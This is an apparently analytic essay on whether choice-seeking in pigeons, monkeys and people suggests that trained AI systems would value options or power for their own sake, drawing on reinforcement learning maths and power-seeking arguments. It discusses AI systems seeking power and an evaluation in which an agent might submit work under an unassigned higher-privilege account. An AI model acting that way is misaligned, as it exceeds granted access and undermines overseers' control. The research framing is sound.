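# What human and animal option-seeking implies for the motivations of trained AI systems

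## The inference from brains to trained AI

Option-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps available choices, or control over what happens. Animals show it even when the extra choice brings no extra food. In *Freedom and knowledge*, Catania (1975) gave pigeons two white keys to peck. Pecks on one occasionally lit a pair of coloured keys, and a peck on either of these brought food once a fixed interval had passed. Pecks on the other occasionally lit a single coloured key that brought food on the same kind of schedule. The pigeons pecked more at the white key that led to the pair. Psychologists call the pair free choice and the single key forced choice, and have since found a similar preference in rats, monkeys and people.

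Brains learn partly from reward, and so do many AI systems. Some researchers therefore ask whether training could give an AI system a preference for having options, like the one seen in pigeons. Options are often useful, and a system that keeps them for that reason needs no special explanation. It is harder to say whether a trained system would want options more than the reward they bring would justify.

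### Values, rewards and estimates

Something has instrumental value when it is worth having because of what it leads to. A spare tyre has it, and loses it on the day the driver sells the car. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, gives the idea a formal shape. Let $U$ assign a value to each whole course of events, let $h$ be what has happened so far, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be a model of the environment. A plan $\pi$ is then worth

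$$V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}^{\pi}[U \mid h],$$

which is the average value of the outcomes the plan would produce. An option has instrumental value if the best plan that keeps it scores higher than the best plan that gives it up. $U$ itself need not mention options at all. The comparison depends on costs and on the model, so an agent with a wrong model may hold on to an option that does it no good.

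Intrinsic value is the value an agent places on something apart from what it leads to. The evidence for it is that the agent gives up reward to get the thing even when it is useless. For choice, the amount given up is called the choice premium, which is how much reward an agent forgoes to choose for itself rather than receive an equally good assigned option. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) measured this premium in people, who could either pick one of two images or take one assigned by the computer. The better image was rewarded 75% of the time. On average, people became indifferent between choosing and taking the assigned image only when the assigned image was rewarded about 88% of the time, or 17% more often than the better image. The reward was a euro sign on the screen with no fixed sum of money behind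 it, and the experimenters expected that direct payment could shrink the premium.

Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Take a program that learns noughts and crosses by playing many games. Its reward function, the rule that says how much reward each state or action yields, is short: 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Its value function is the learner's estimate of the total future reward that follows from a state, and in this case it is a table with one number for each position on the board. The designer starts every undecided position at 0.5. The program then corrects the numbers as it plays, by the rule

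$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)],$$

where $S_t$ is the position before a move, $S_{t+1}$ the position after it, and $\alpha$ a small step size. If a position at 0.5 leads to a position at 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the earlier position rises to 0.54.

The bracketed term is a prediction error, which in the simplest case is the reward received minus the reward expected. A pigeon that expects one pellet and gets two has an error of plus one. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, the estimate for the next position is used in place of the reward that has yet to arrive. Neurons that release the chemical dopamine respond much like a prediction error. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, reports that they fire more when a reward is better than predicted, show no response when it is fully predicted, and fire less when it is worse. The review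 likens this response to the teaching signal in this family of algorithms, and much of the case for comparing brains with trained AI depends on that similarity.

The noughts-and-crosses program also shows how a learner can come to rate options highly. A position with two ways to complete a line on the next move is as good as won, because the opponent can block only one of them. The program's number for such a position therefore climbs towards 1, although the reward function gives no reward for having two ways to win. The value of these options is still instrumental, because if the rules changed so that these positions no longer won, the prediction errors would turn negative and the numbers would fall. The inference from brains to AI requires a liking for options that would persist after such a change.

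Researchers also have a measure of how much control an agent has. Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions can determine its future states. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, illustrate it with a small grid. An agent that fixed boxes hem in can only shuttle between two squares, and its empowerment is very low. An open route raises it, and boxes that the agent can push aside raise it further. They compute it from the mutual information between an action $a$ and a later state $s_*$, given the present state $s$:

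$$I(a; s_* \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s_* \mid s, a)}{P(s_* \mid s)}\right].$$

If the action makes no difference to what comes later, the two probabilities are equal and the result is zero. If four moves are equally frequent and each always leads to a different square, knowing the move gives two bits of information about where the agent will be next. The calculation does not include the agent's goals. Song and colleagues also found that language-model agents with more empowerment tend to earn more reward at their tasks. A high empowerment score is therefore poor evidence about motive, because an agent that is good at its work will usually have a good deal of control over its surroundings, whatever it values.

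### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument from animals to AI comes down to four premises:

1. People and animals value choice beyond what it earns them.
2. Reward learning within a lifetime produced that value.
3. AI training resembles that learning, and takes place where options often pay.
4. Nothing in training removes the resulting drive.

If all four hold, there is good reason to expect trained AI systems to want options for their own sake. If any one fails, the animal evidence no longer supports that conclusion, but it could still be true. An AI system might pick up the same drive by imitating people, or a designer might build it in on purpose. Some researchers already train agents with a reward that includes a measure of how much control the agent has.

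A bird's preference for the two-key side is only preliminary evidence for the premise that animals value choice beyond the rewards it brings. The bird might be gathering information, relieving boredom, or keeping its options open in case its tastes change. In each case choice is a means to something else, so Munuera and colleagues argue that the preference should fade once the animal has what it was after, for instance when there is nothing left to discover. Experimenters can test this by checking whether the preference holds steady long after the animal has learned the reward for each option, which would count in favour of the premise.

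The origin of the preference is harder to settle. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, still found the preference after matching the number and variety of lights on each side, and left two explanations open. Individual birds may learn that whatever they want at a given moment is more often available under free choice, or evolution may have favoured animals that like free choice without having to learn this. Munuera and colleagues lean towards evolution, suggesting that choice may have gained intrinsic value because it was beneficial in the environment where the learning system evolved. One finding also fits the learning explanation poorly. If birds prefer choice because more alternatives have served them better, more keys should produce a stronger preference, but Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-choice preference when one alternative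 is rarely or never chosen*, point out that the preference does not reliably grow with the number of keys.

If the preference for choice is innate, an experiment on pigeons is evidence about what natural selection builds into a learner, but much weaker evidence about what reward does to a learner that starts without that preference.

The premise about AI training has two parts, one about the environment and one about the likeness between AI training and learning in brains. The first has mathematical support. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. An agent that learns well in such environments will often be rewarded for doing so. But optimal behaviour in this sense does not require valuing options for their own sake. *How Could AI Eliminate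 Humanity?* likewise concludes from these results that behaviour people describe as power-seeking can be optimal under a criterion that gives power no intrinsic value. The second part of the premise depends on the particular algorithms. Dopamine neurons and a noughts-and-crosses program share a teaching signal, but that does not show that every method of training AI uses it.

The remaining premise is that training does not undo the drive. An agent that seeks useless options loses a little reward each time, so training in settings where extra options bring no reward should weaken the drive. The premise therefore requires that such settings be rare or that the loss be too small to affect training. Small agents do sometimes learn to pursue a means as if it were the goal. One that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad (2026),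 in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that a simple agent like this may acquire the intrinsic goal of collecting keys, but thinks this is much less likely in a system that has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, by contrast, argues that training on many tasks that involve gaining power could reinforce power-seeking for the AI's own sake.

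### Three routes to power

Writers on AI risk usually speak of power where psychologists speak of choice or control. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes three ways AI systems could gain power. They could pursue it as a means to other goals, as when a system trying to prove a theorem acquires more computers to search for the proof. They could pursue it as a final goal. Or they could gain it without pursuing it, for example because people hand it to them. Ngo illustrates the third way with an agent that plays the stock market very well without understanding how its trades affect society.

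Ngo notes that most of the debate has been about power as a means to other goals. People find this easy to imagine because they earn and save money themselves, and can picture a more intelligent agent doing it better. But Ngo adds that evolution has given people many useful short-term drives, including a drive towards power itself, which makes it difficult to tell how much of human influence-seeking comes from reasoning about its usefulness. Humanity took over the world through many individuals each extending their influence a little, with a better tool or a longer journey, without anyone planning across centuries.

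The remark weakens two inferences from human behavior. An inborn drive could explain much of the power-seeking in human history, so that history is weaker evidence than it looks that intelligent agents come to seek power by reasoning. And if the drive is inborn, people are also a poor guide to what learning from reward produces on its own.

Thorstad criticizes the means route on different grounds, observing that a thing can be useful for nearly all of an agent's goals without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. So an instrumental motive to seek options has limits even when the options are useful, and how strict those limits are depends on what else the agent values.

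The two motives lead to different behaviour when having options no longer brings reward. An agent that wants control only for what it brings will then lose interest in it, so a designer can remove the incentive by changing the task, for instance by guaranteeing the resources the agent would otherwise try to secure. An agent that values control intrinsically will keep seeking it after such a change, and will give up some of its task reward to do so. It may also seek control in tasks where control isn't useful and where nobody thought to check for it. Incentives alone are therefore enough to predict the first agent's behaviour but not the second's.

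### The useless-option test

Either motive would lead an agent to take useful options, so watching it take them cannot reveal which motive it has. The useless-option test checks whether the agent also takes options or control that cannot help with its task.

| Offer | Agent with only an instrumental motive | Agent that also values options intrinsically |
|---|---|---|
| The option helps with the task | Takes it | Takes it |
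| The option cannot help and is free | Has no preference | Takes it |
| The option cannot help and costs reward | Declines it | Takes it while the cost is below its choice premium |

The bottom row is the most informative. An indifferent agent will take an option about half the time by chance if doing so has no downside, but even a slight downside gives it a reason to stop.

Catania, de Souza and Ono ran something close to this test on pigeons. A green key produced food after 20 seconds, a yellow key after 40 seconds and a red key never. The first food ended the round, so the birds pecked green almost exclusively, whether the other key was yellow or red. They still slightly preferred the side that offered green with yellow, at about 52.5 of every 100 pecks. Catania and his colleagues compare the birds to a diner who nearly always orders seafood but slightly prefers the restaurant that also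 serves meat.

The yellow key was not quite a useless option. Pecking either it or the red key was rewarded at first, but in the last stage of training before the test only the yellow key still brought a reward, and that recent history may have affected how the birds valued it. The same difficulty arises with any learner. An agent trained where options always led to reward will start the test with high estimates for them in its value function, and may take a useless option because those estimates are out of date. If the agent is still learning, more rounds will help, since a mistaken estimate should shrink with each unrewarded choice while an intrinsic liking for options should hold steady. If training has ended and the system no longer updates, the mistaken estimate will never shrink, and the resulting behavior will look very much like an intrinsic liking.

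Prudence can also look like wanting options for their own sake. A person who saves money with no purchase in mind may be preparing for unexpected expenses. So the offer must rule out later uses of the options as well as present ones, and the agent must have good reason to believe that both are ruled out.

Permission is a further complication with AI agents that follow instructions, because an agent may leave an option alone only because someone has forbidden it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) addresses this by comparing two versions of the same office-style task. Both versions permit a shortcut, but it helps in only one of them. In one task, the agent must submit a computing job before a deadline, and the shortcut is to submit it under a higher-privilege account that nobody assigned to it. If the agent takes the shortcut just as often where it is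 useless, usefulness is not what attracts it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues still warn against inferring a motive from a single action, since an agent may take such a shortcut because its instructions were ambiguous or because it has learned to associate that kind of action with that kind of task.

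## Choice experiments with people and animals

Most experiments on the value of choice have two stages. The subject first picks a side, "free" or "forced", and then acts, choosing its own action on the free side and taking an assigned one on the forced side. Only the action can be rewarded, and the assigned action is usually rewarded as well as the best action on the free side. Before the test, the subject practises on both sides and learns how well each action is rewarded. A subject that cares only about reward should then pick free about half the time.

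Munuera and colleagues credit Voss and Homzie with popularising the design. In 1970 Voss and Homzie reported that rats took a maze path with a choice of routes over a direct path, although both led to the same outcome. Later versions use keys for pigeons to peck or pictures on a screen, which give the experimenter more control over how the two sides differ. This control matters because, besides allowing a choice, a menu of two items is more varied than a single item and more likely to contain something the subject already likes.

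### Pigeons and monkeys

Catania and Sagvolden found that pigeons still preferred free choice when the lights on the two sides matched. Each side had four keys. Green keys brought food after a fixed time, and red keys never did. The free side had three green keys and one red, and the forced side had one green and three red.

Other differences are harder to remove. Pigeons like to peck larger keys, and two keys give a bird more surface than one. When experimenters set one standard key against two smaller keys with the same total area, the birds usually preferred the single larger key. A bird may also have a favourite place to peck, which the free side always offers and the forced side may not. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference for spatial location* (2026) describes a test of this idea with eleven pigeons, in which every second-stage choice was rewarded half the time.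 Three birds preferred to have a choice, seven were roughly indifferent, and one preferred to have none. Two of the three that preferred choice also strongly preferred one key location.

A pigeon's measured preference for free choice also depends partly on its recent experience. Ono (2004), in *Effects of experience on preference between forced and free choice*, exposed pigeons to only forced choices, only free choices, or a mixture of both before testing them. Their preference quickly shifted towards whichever kind of choice they had not encountered recently.

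Some animals avoid a choice when one of the options is bad. In *Escape from freedom* (Hayes and colleagues, 1981), pigeons could go to a side that offered a choice between a little food soon and more food later, or to a side that offered only the larger, later meal. When the quick meal was a poor one, they preferred the side without it. Perhaps they would have taken the quick meal if it had been there, and did better by avoiding it.

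Macaques showed a similar limit in work by Suzuki, which Addessi and colleagues (2010) summarise. The monkeys preferred choosing from three items to receiving an assigned one when two of the three matched the assigned item and the third was worse. When only one matched and the other two were worse, they took the assigned item. Both menus included an item as good as the assigned one, so the monkeys seem to have reacted to the menu's overall quality or to the chance of picking a worse item. Two worse items were enough to outweigh whatever value they placed on choosing.

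The most carefully controlled experiment with monkeys comes from Georgia State University, where researchers tested six capuchins and five rhesus macaques. Each monkey had to complete four short computer tasks, such as chasing a moving circle with a cursor, and could earn up to four food pellets on each. Before every round, it picked either an icon that let it choose the order of the tasks or one that had the computer set the order. In the "yoked" version, the computer copied the order the monkey had most recently chosen, so a monkey that picked the computer's icon got an order it liked and gave up only the act of choosing.

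At first the monkeys showed no preference. Over ten sets of rounds, capuchins picked the choice icon 53.5% of the time and macaques 51.9%, and no individual differed reliably from chance. The researchers then replaced the copied order with a random one. After long training, six of the eleven monkeys preferred choice with the first pair of icons, and all eleven did with the third pair, at rates from 67% to 99%. But a random order is slightly worse for the monkey, because it earns the same number of pellets but may have to wait longer for the tasks it prefers and finishes fastest.

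When the copied order returned, most of the preference disappeared. With the first new pair of icons, only one of the eleven monkeys reliably favoured choice, taking it in 54% of rounds. With the third pair, four of the five macaques favoured it, in 55% to 64% of rounds, but none of the five remaining capuchins did. The researchers reported that no monkey preferred the assigned order, but they used a one-sided test that could only detect a preference for choice. One capuchin took the assigned order in 77% of its rounds with the first pair of icons, and another did so in 63%.

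*Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023), a review of research on captive animals, reports that the monkeys kept their preference for choosing when the assigned order matched their own earlier selections. That holds for some of the macaques after thousands of rounds, but the group as a whole chose mainly to get the order they liked.

### What people pay to choose

The evidence from people is stronger. In the first experiment by Munuera and colleagues, 58 adults chose between a free option, which let them pick an abstract image themselves, and a forced option, which assigned them one. The best free image and the assigned image were equally likely to be rewarded, with a probability of 50%, 75% or 100% depending on the block of trials. People chose the free option on 64% of trials on average, and this rate hardly changed between blocks. The forced option still required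 them to press a key for the assigned image, so it did not save them that effort.

Of these, the 100% block comes closest to a test with useless options. When people chose freely, one image always gave a reward and the other never did, while the assigned image always gave a reward. Choosing could not win anything extra, and a lapse in attention could lose a reward. People earned a reward on 98.9% of the trials where they chose for themselves and 100% of those where they took the assigned image, yet they picked free choice on 66% of trials. Seventeen of the 58 participants did not favour free choice over the whole experiment, so the preference is common but not universal.

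The choice premium given in the first section comes from a second experiment, with 36 other people. The assigned image paid more than the best free image in two of the experiment's three blocks. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes people always took the better image when they chose for themselves.

| Assigned image pays | Best free image pays | Share of trials on which people picked free | Rewards given up per 100 trials |
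|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 68% | none |
| 85% | 75% | 49% | about 5 |
| 95% | 75% | 39% | about 8 |

The 88% point of indifference comes from a curve fitted to these results. It is an average, so some people may be willing to give up a great deal and others nothing. Even in the last block, 32 of the 36 people picked free at least once. A few of those picks may have been slips, or checks on whether the odds had changed, although the experimenters had told everyone that the odds would stay the same.

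The premium can't be expressed in money because the euro signs stood for no fixed sum. Participants received 40 euros for the session, 10 of which the experimenters had presented as a bonus for doing every trial correctly. Munuera and colleagues expect that a large enough payment for each success would abolish the preference in most people. Choice could still have intrinsic value in that case, because a fixed premium can determine what people choose when little is at stake and still be outweighed by a large payment. But participants' willingness to give up a symbol on a screen is weak evidence that they would give up money.

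*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people and animals preferred to choose even when choosing took more effort and brought no better outcome. It also describes people who preferred to choose when the choice affected only how much money they might lose. The preference can therefore hold even when the options are unpleasant, although the pigeons and macaques above show that a bad option can sometimes put an animal off choosing.

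Attitudes to risk explain part of the difference between people. Munuera and colleagues fitted mathematical models to each person's picks in the first experiment. Of the 58 participants, 16 fitted best as pessimists, meaning they gave weight to the worst thing that could follow from choosing. Most of them liked choice when both free images paid 50%. As the gap between the good and bad image widened, they turned away from choice, although they rarely or never picked the bad image. The other participants became slightly keener on choice as the gap grew. The two trends cancelled out, so the group average looked flat.

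For 14 of the 16 pessimists, the best-fitting model also included a bonus for rewards they had earned by choosing. A person can therefore value choice and still avoid it, if the fear of choosing badly is stronger. The same problem affects a useless-option test if the options carry any risk, because a subject that values choice may still decline them to avoid the risk.

### Whether the control has to be real

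If people like choice because it gives them control, they should like it less when their actions less reliably determine the outcome. A third experiment by Munuera and colleagues tested this with the 36 people from the second. Every image now gave a reward 75% of the time, so no choice could increase the reward. In some blocks, the computer swapped the selected image for the other one on 15% or 30% of trials. It did the same after forced selections, so that the swaps would not make only the free option less appealing.

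With no swaps, people chose the free option on 69% of trials. That rate fell by 2.4 percentage points when the computer swapped 15% of selections and by 5.4 points when it swapped 30%, but neither drop was statistically significant. However, as swaps became more common, people returned to the free option less often after a forced trial, though they chose it again just as often after a free trial.

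Swaps also changed how people responded to rewards. After a normal free trial, people tended to stay with an image that had brought a reward and to move away from one that had not. After a swap, they mostly repeated their original selection whether or not they had been rewarded. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to keep a sense of control when something threatens it. It might equally be a sensible way to learn, since a reward that follows someone else's selection is weak evidence about one's own. The 2022 draft was titled *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*, whereas the published version concludes only that choice seeking "may be associated with the desire for control".

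The experiment also did not remove control entirely. With 30% swaps, the key press still determined the image on 70% of trials. With 50% swaps, it would have had no effect on which image appeared, so any remaining preference would have been for the act of choosing itself.

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, approached the question from the other side by asking whether people prefer choices that make a difference. Twenty-four students played an imaginary casino in which slot machines paid out coloured tokens. Before each round, a student picked one of two rooms and then had to play the two machines in it. In some rooms both machines gave the same mix of colours, so it made no difference which one the student played. In others the mixes differed. The measure of difference is

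$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o P_1(o)\log_2\frac{P_1(o)}{M(o)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_o P_2(o)\log_2\frac{P_2(o)}{M(o)},$$

where $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are the chances that each machine gives token $o$, and $M(o)$ is the average of the two. For an agent that uses both machines equally often, this equals the mutual information in the empowerment measure. Two identical machines score zero. The varied rooms had one machine that gave green tokens 70% of the time and red 30%, and another that gave blue 70% of the time and red 30%. They scored 0.7 bits.

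Students clearly preferred the varied rooms when all the machines had the same expected payout. In a second experiment, with 24 other students, each round offered one room where the student played and one where the computer alternated between the machines. The varied room lost its appeal when the computer played there, so students were not just after a greater range of colours. They also cared more about playing for themselves when both rooms were varied than when both had identical machines.

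Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that flexible control may have intrinsic value, but their game also gave students a monetary reason to want it. The tokens' cash values changed every few rounds, and students learned the new values only after committing to a room. If blue and green tokens are worth \$2 and red \$1, every machine pays \$1.70 on average. If blue then falls to \$1 and red rises to \$3, the green machine pays \$2.30 and the blue machine \$1.60. A varied room insured students against such changes because it let them switch to the green machine, which they couldn't do in a room with two blue machines.

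The same arithmetic explains the rounds in which the rooms differed in value. Mistry and Liljeholm valued a varied room at \$1.95, the average of its two machines, and concluded that students had given up money for control. But a student who played only the better machine would have made \$2.30 there, the same as in a room with two good machines. Someone who wanted only money would have been indifferent between those two rooms and would have strongly preferred the varied room to one with two bad machines, which is roughly how the students behaved. Mistry and Liljeholm also say that the preference might shrink or vanish if token values stayed fixed, and the money was imaginary. Their results are good evidence that people notice how much their actions can change, but they provide little evidence that people value this control beyond what it could earn them.

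### Options that disappear

Free-versus-forced experiments measure whether a subject wants a choice it could have. In another kind of experiment, the subject may lose an option it already has. The best-known human version is a computer game by Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely in which players click on doors and collect money in the rooms behind them. When doors would disappear if neglected, players spent effort and money to keep them open, even doors that seemed to interest them little. Neither practice nor information about what the rooms paid stopped them. The last experiment suggested that players were motivated by a dislike of losing things rather than a wish for flexibility.

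Someone who values having options will go out of their way to acquire new ones, whereas someone who hates losing options will keep the ones they have but may make no effort to get more.

Englund and Cronin describe a similar test that Perdue and Brown ran on capuchins. The monkeys chose between two icons that gave the same amount of food overall but with different degrees of risk. After each choice, the icon the monkey had not picked shrank, and it disappeared if the monkey kept ignoring it. Picking a shrunken icon restored it to full size. The capuchins periodically picked the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen.

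Englund and Cronin take this as a sign that having choices has value beyond that of the options themselves. However, the monkeys gave up little to keep their choices. Both icons gave the same amount of food on average, so visiting the less-liked one only exposed a capuchin to a level of risk it did not prefer. The behaviour could also be prudence, since the monkeys could not tell from the game that their first source of food was safe. A stricter test would make the less-liked icon provide less food and let the animals learn over a long period that their favourite never fails.

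### Curiosity, variety and habit

A search for information or for a better image does not seem to explain why people preferred free choice in the 100% block. They had settled on the right image after about a dozen practice trials, so such a search should have ended long before the test did, but their preference stayed level throughout. The explanation was reasonable to suspect because Catania found that pigeons preferred informative signals to uninformative ones in the same set of experiments that showed their preference for free choice.

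Variety is harder to rule out as an explanation. People in the 100% block almost always took the same image, so they were not using the variety that free choice gave them, but they might still have liked having it available. The experiment with the swaps is evidence against this. On forced trials the computer assigned one of two images at random, which gave as much variety as choosing, and people still preferred to choose. As Munuera and colleagues point out, people seem to have wanted control over the selection, not just a range of possible outcomes.

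People might also pick free to avoid a bad assignment. This explains much of the monkeys' behaviour, since their preference was strongest when the alternative was a random order, but it explains less of the human result. After each block of the second experiment, participants estimated how often the images paid. They were about as accurate for the assigned images as for the free ones, so they did not think the computer was cheating them.

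In a subtler version of the same idea, Mistry and Liljeholm note that an assigned item may not be the one a person had in mind, and that the mismatch could be unpleasant even when the item is just as good. Most experiments comparing free and forced choice cannot rule this out. This may not matter much for the inference to AI, because someone who gives up reward to avoid being overruled is still giving it up for control.

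People also often come to like an option more after picking it in a close decision, which would make the free side look better than it was. But that effect appears when the options are nearly equal, and here one image always gave a reward while the other never did. Munuera and colleagues found that their data fitted best if people added a fixed bonus to every reward they had earned by choosing, though they note that a learner with different learning rates for good and bad surprises could produce nearly the same behaviour.

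These experiments do less to rule out habit than any other explanation. Adults have spent decades in settings where choosing for themselves usually works out better, and they may bring that expectation into the laboratory. In the first experiment, people preferred free choice from the start of the test, although the practice trials had never asked them to pick between free and forced choice, so they must have arrived with the preference or formed it very quickly.

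The experiment also did little to correct a mistaken habit. In the 100% block, choosing lost participants only about one reward in a hundred, too little to teach them much. Choosing lost them considerably more in the second experiment, and their preference for it still did not fall reliably over the trials, which counts somewhat in favour of an intrinsic value. But each block lasted only about 40 test trials, a short time to unlearn a habit of thirty years, and participants had little incentive to try because their pay did not depend on the result.

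### Inborn or learned

The experiments above bear only indirectly on the second premise of the argument from animals to AI, that reward learning within a lifetime produced the preference for choice. Englund and Cronin cite Leotti and colleagues' view that access to choice has evolved into a biological need, because control over the surroundings helps an animal survive. Pigeons, rats, monkeys and people all show some preference for choice, which is consistent with this view. It is equally consistent with the preference being learned, since all of these animals learn from reward and live in places where a second option is often useful.

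The monkeys at Georgia State are the best evidence that option-seeking changes with training. Their preference for choice over a random order grew from one pair of icons to the next, and with the third pair it was already present in the first 40 rounds. They had evidently learned something that carried over to new pictures. They may have come to value choice because it kept leading to the order they liked, or they may have liked choice all along and needed hundreds of rounds to learn that one of the icons provided it.

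The copied-order results slightly favour the learning account. If the capuchins had an inborn liking for choosing itself, it should have emerged once they understood the icons, and by then they had shown that they could learn such icons well. No lasting preference emerged. The macaques did develop a modest preference, but only after long experience with a version of the game in which choosing brought them a better order. This is roughly what one would expect if reward had taught them to like choosing and they continued to like it after it stopped helping them. However, the pattern comes from five animals, and the researchers did not set out to test it.

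Early experience with reward also appears to have lasting effects on how an animal deals with control. Ly and colleagues describe studies in which some young monkeys could control when they received treats, while others received treats regardless of what they did. Those with control later coped more actively with stress. The others were more anxious and explored less in new situations. Ly and colleagues suggest that repeated experience of control in particular settings can build a general belief about how controllable the world is. However, the studies measured coping and exploration, not what the monkeys would give up for a choice. The findings are also compatible with an inborn drive, since many inborn drives strengthen or weaken with experience.

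Every subject in this section's choice experiments brought past experience to the task. The human volunteers were adults. The Georgia State monkeys were between 4 and 19 years old and had all taken part in earlier computer experiments. The pigeons had to learn to peck keys for food before experimenters could test whether they preferred having a choice. Making the choice and no-choice options equally rewarding controls for what subjects gain by choosing during the session, but not for what they gained by choosing before it.

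A cleaner comparison would raise two groups of young animals, one where choosing regularly brings better food and one where it never does, and then offer both a choice that gains them nothing. If only the first group preferred to choose, the preference would likely come from reward learning, but if both did, it would probably be inborn. Retraining adults could also help. After thousands of trials in which choosing brought worse rewards, a learned preference should have weakened or reversed, while an inborn one should return once choosing and not choosing were rewarded equally again.

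## How reward learning can make choice itself valuable

An animal could learn to like choosing because choosing usually brings more reward. It could also learn this when choosing brings no extra reward, if its brain learns more from a reward that follows its own choice than from the same reward after an assigned one. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, proposed that people learn this way. In their model, a better-than-expected result has a larger effect on learning after a free choice, so people overvalue the rewarding things they picked themselves.

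The idea came from work on credit assignment, the problem of how a brain reinforces only the circuits that earned a reward. Cockburn told Brown University (2014) that the team had not set out to explain the preference for chosen things, but expected it to follow from their answer to that problem.

### The model step by step

Cockburn and colleagues place their solution in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. One of these structures, the striatum, contains "go" neurons, which promote an action, and "no-go" neurons, which hold it back. A free choice that turns out well then has the following effects:

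1. Signals in the striatum build up in favour of one action.
2. Once they are strong enough, a neighbouring region releases a brake and the action goes ahead.
3. The same region also takes a brake off the dopamine neurons, so an unexpected reward at that moment produces a larger burst of dopamine.
4. The larger burst strengthens the go connections for that action, and weakens its no-go connections, by more than usual.

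An assigned action does not trigger the extra release, so the burst that follows it stays at its normal size.

The learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, as the noughts-and-crosses program does. The model multiplies this correction by a constant greater than one only when the choice was free and the error was positive.

Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, point out that this multiplication need not represent a larger dopamine burst. People may pay more attention when they have to earn a reward by choosing well than when they follow an instruction, and closer attention could strengthen learning just as much. The results count against another explanation, that the value of each option fluctuates at random and people tend to pick an option when it happens to look good. That should produce the strongest bias for options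 of low value, and the experiment found the opposite. Whether the cause is dopamine or attention matters little for a comparison with AI, because either would make learning lopsided after free choices.

### The experiment and the gene

Eighty people learned about Japanese characters, each of which won or lost a point, with a fixed chance of winning that ranged from 20% to 80%. Participants could choose either character in pairs from one set of six, but had to take the marked character in pairs from a second set of six. The computer replayed each participant's free choices in the second set, so each character in the first set had a counterpart in the second with the same history. A simple learning model would give both characters the same value.

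This replay solves a problem with older experiments, in which people chose between two items that seemed equally good and later rated the chosen one higher. Niv and colleagues explain that choosing may have prompted people to work out more precisely what each item was worth, and that the chosen item might have been slightly better from the start.

In the test, participants saw a free character beside its matched forced character and picked the one they thought more likely to win. They clearly preferred the free one for all three characters that won more often than they lost, but showed no such preference for the three that mostly lost. This suggests that the bias depends on reward, because a general fondness for things one has chosen would have raised the value of the losing characters too.

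Cockburn and colleagues also tested their participants for variants of DARPP-32, a gene that affects how strongly cells in the striatum respond to dopamine's reinforcing effect. In people with a variant linked to stronger learning from reward, the bias was largest for characters that won 80% of the time. In the other participants, it was largest for characters that won 60% of the time and shrank as the odds improved. The model reproduced both patterns when the team changed the balance between learning in the go and no-go pathways. This links the bias to reward learning in the basal ganglia, but Niv and colleagues note that the gene probably does not act on the amplifier itself, so we can't learn from this result how the amplifier works.

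Cockburn and colleagues regard the bias as a side effect of the amplifier, which serves to deliver the learning signal to the right connections but also inflates values. On this account, the preference for a particular chosen thing comes from reward within a lifetime, as the argument from animals to AI requires, but the amplifier itself could still have evolved. To develop the same bias, an AI system would therefore need a similar amplifier in its training algorithm or would have to acquire one through training.

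### Why the overvaluation lasts

Suppose an option pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise pays 0, and let $V$ be the learner's estimate of its value. The learner corrects $V$ at the rate $a_+$ after a positive prediction error and $a_-$ after a negative one. A win then raises the estimate by $a_+(1-V)$, and a loss lowers it by $a_-V$. The average change per trial is

$$p\,a_+(1-V) - (1-p)\,a_-V.$$

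The estimate stops drifting when this is zero, which happens at

$$V^* = \frac{p\,a_+}{p\,a_+ + (1-p)\,a_-}.$$

When the two learning rates are equal, $V^*$ is $p$, the correct value. With $p = 0.5$, $a_+ = 0.3$ and $a_- = 0.1$, it is 0.75. At that estimate, a win adds $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$ and a loss subtracts $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$. Wins and losses are equally frequent, so they cancel out on average, and even with more practice the estimate keeps fluctuating around a value that is 50% too high.

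| Chance of reward | Learned value with equal rates | Learned value with rates 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The overvaluation disappears at both ends of the table. When an option is always rewarded, the learner soon stops being surprised by the outcome, so the weights it gives to good and bad surprises no longer matter.

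This formula is simpler than the model of Cockburn and colleagues, and it does not fit all of their results. It inflates a 25% option as much as a 50% option, whereas their participants showed no bias for characters that mostly lost. One likely reason is that people soon stop picking such characters, so there are few rewards to amplify. The full model also tracks go and no-go signals separately, while the formula uses a single number. The formula also fits only part of the gene result. With these rates, it inflates a 60% option by 0.22 and an 80% option by only 0.12, which matches the people whose bias shrank as the odds improved but not those whose bias grew.

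### From a chosen item to the choice itself

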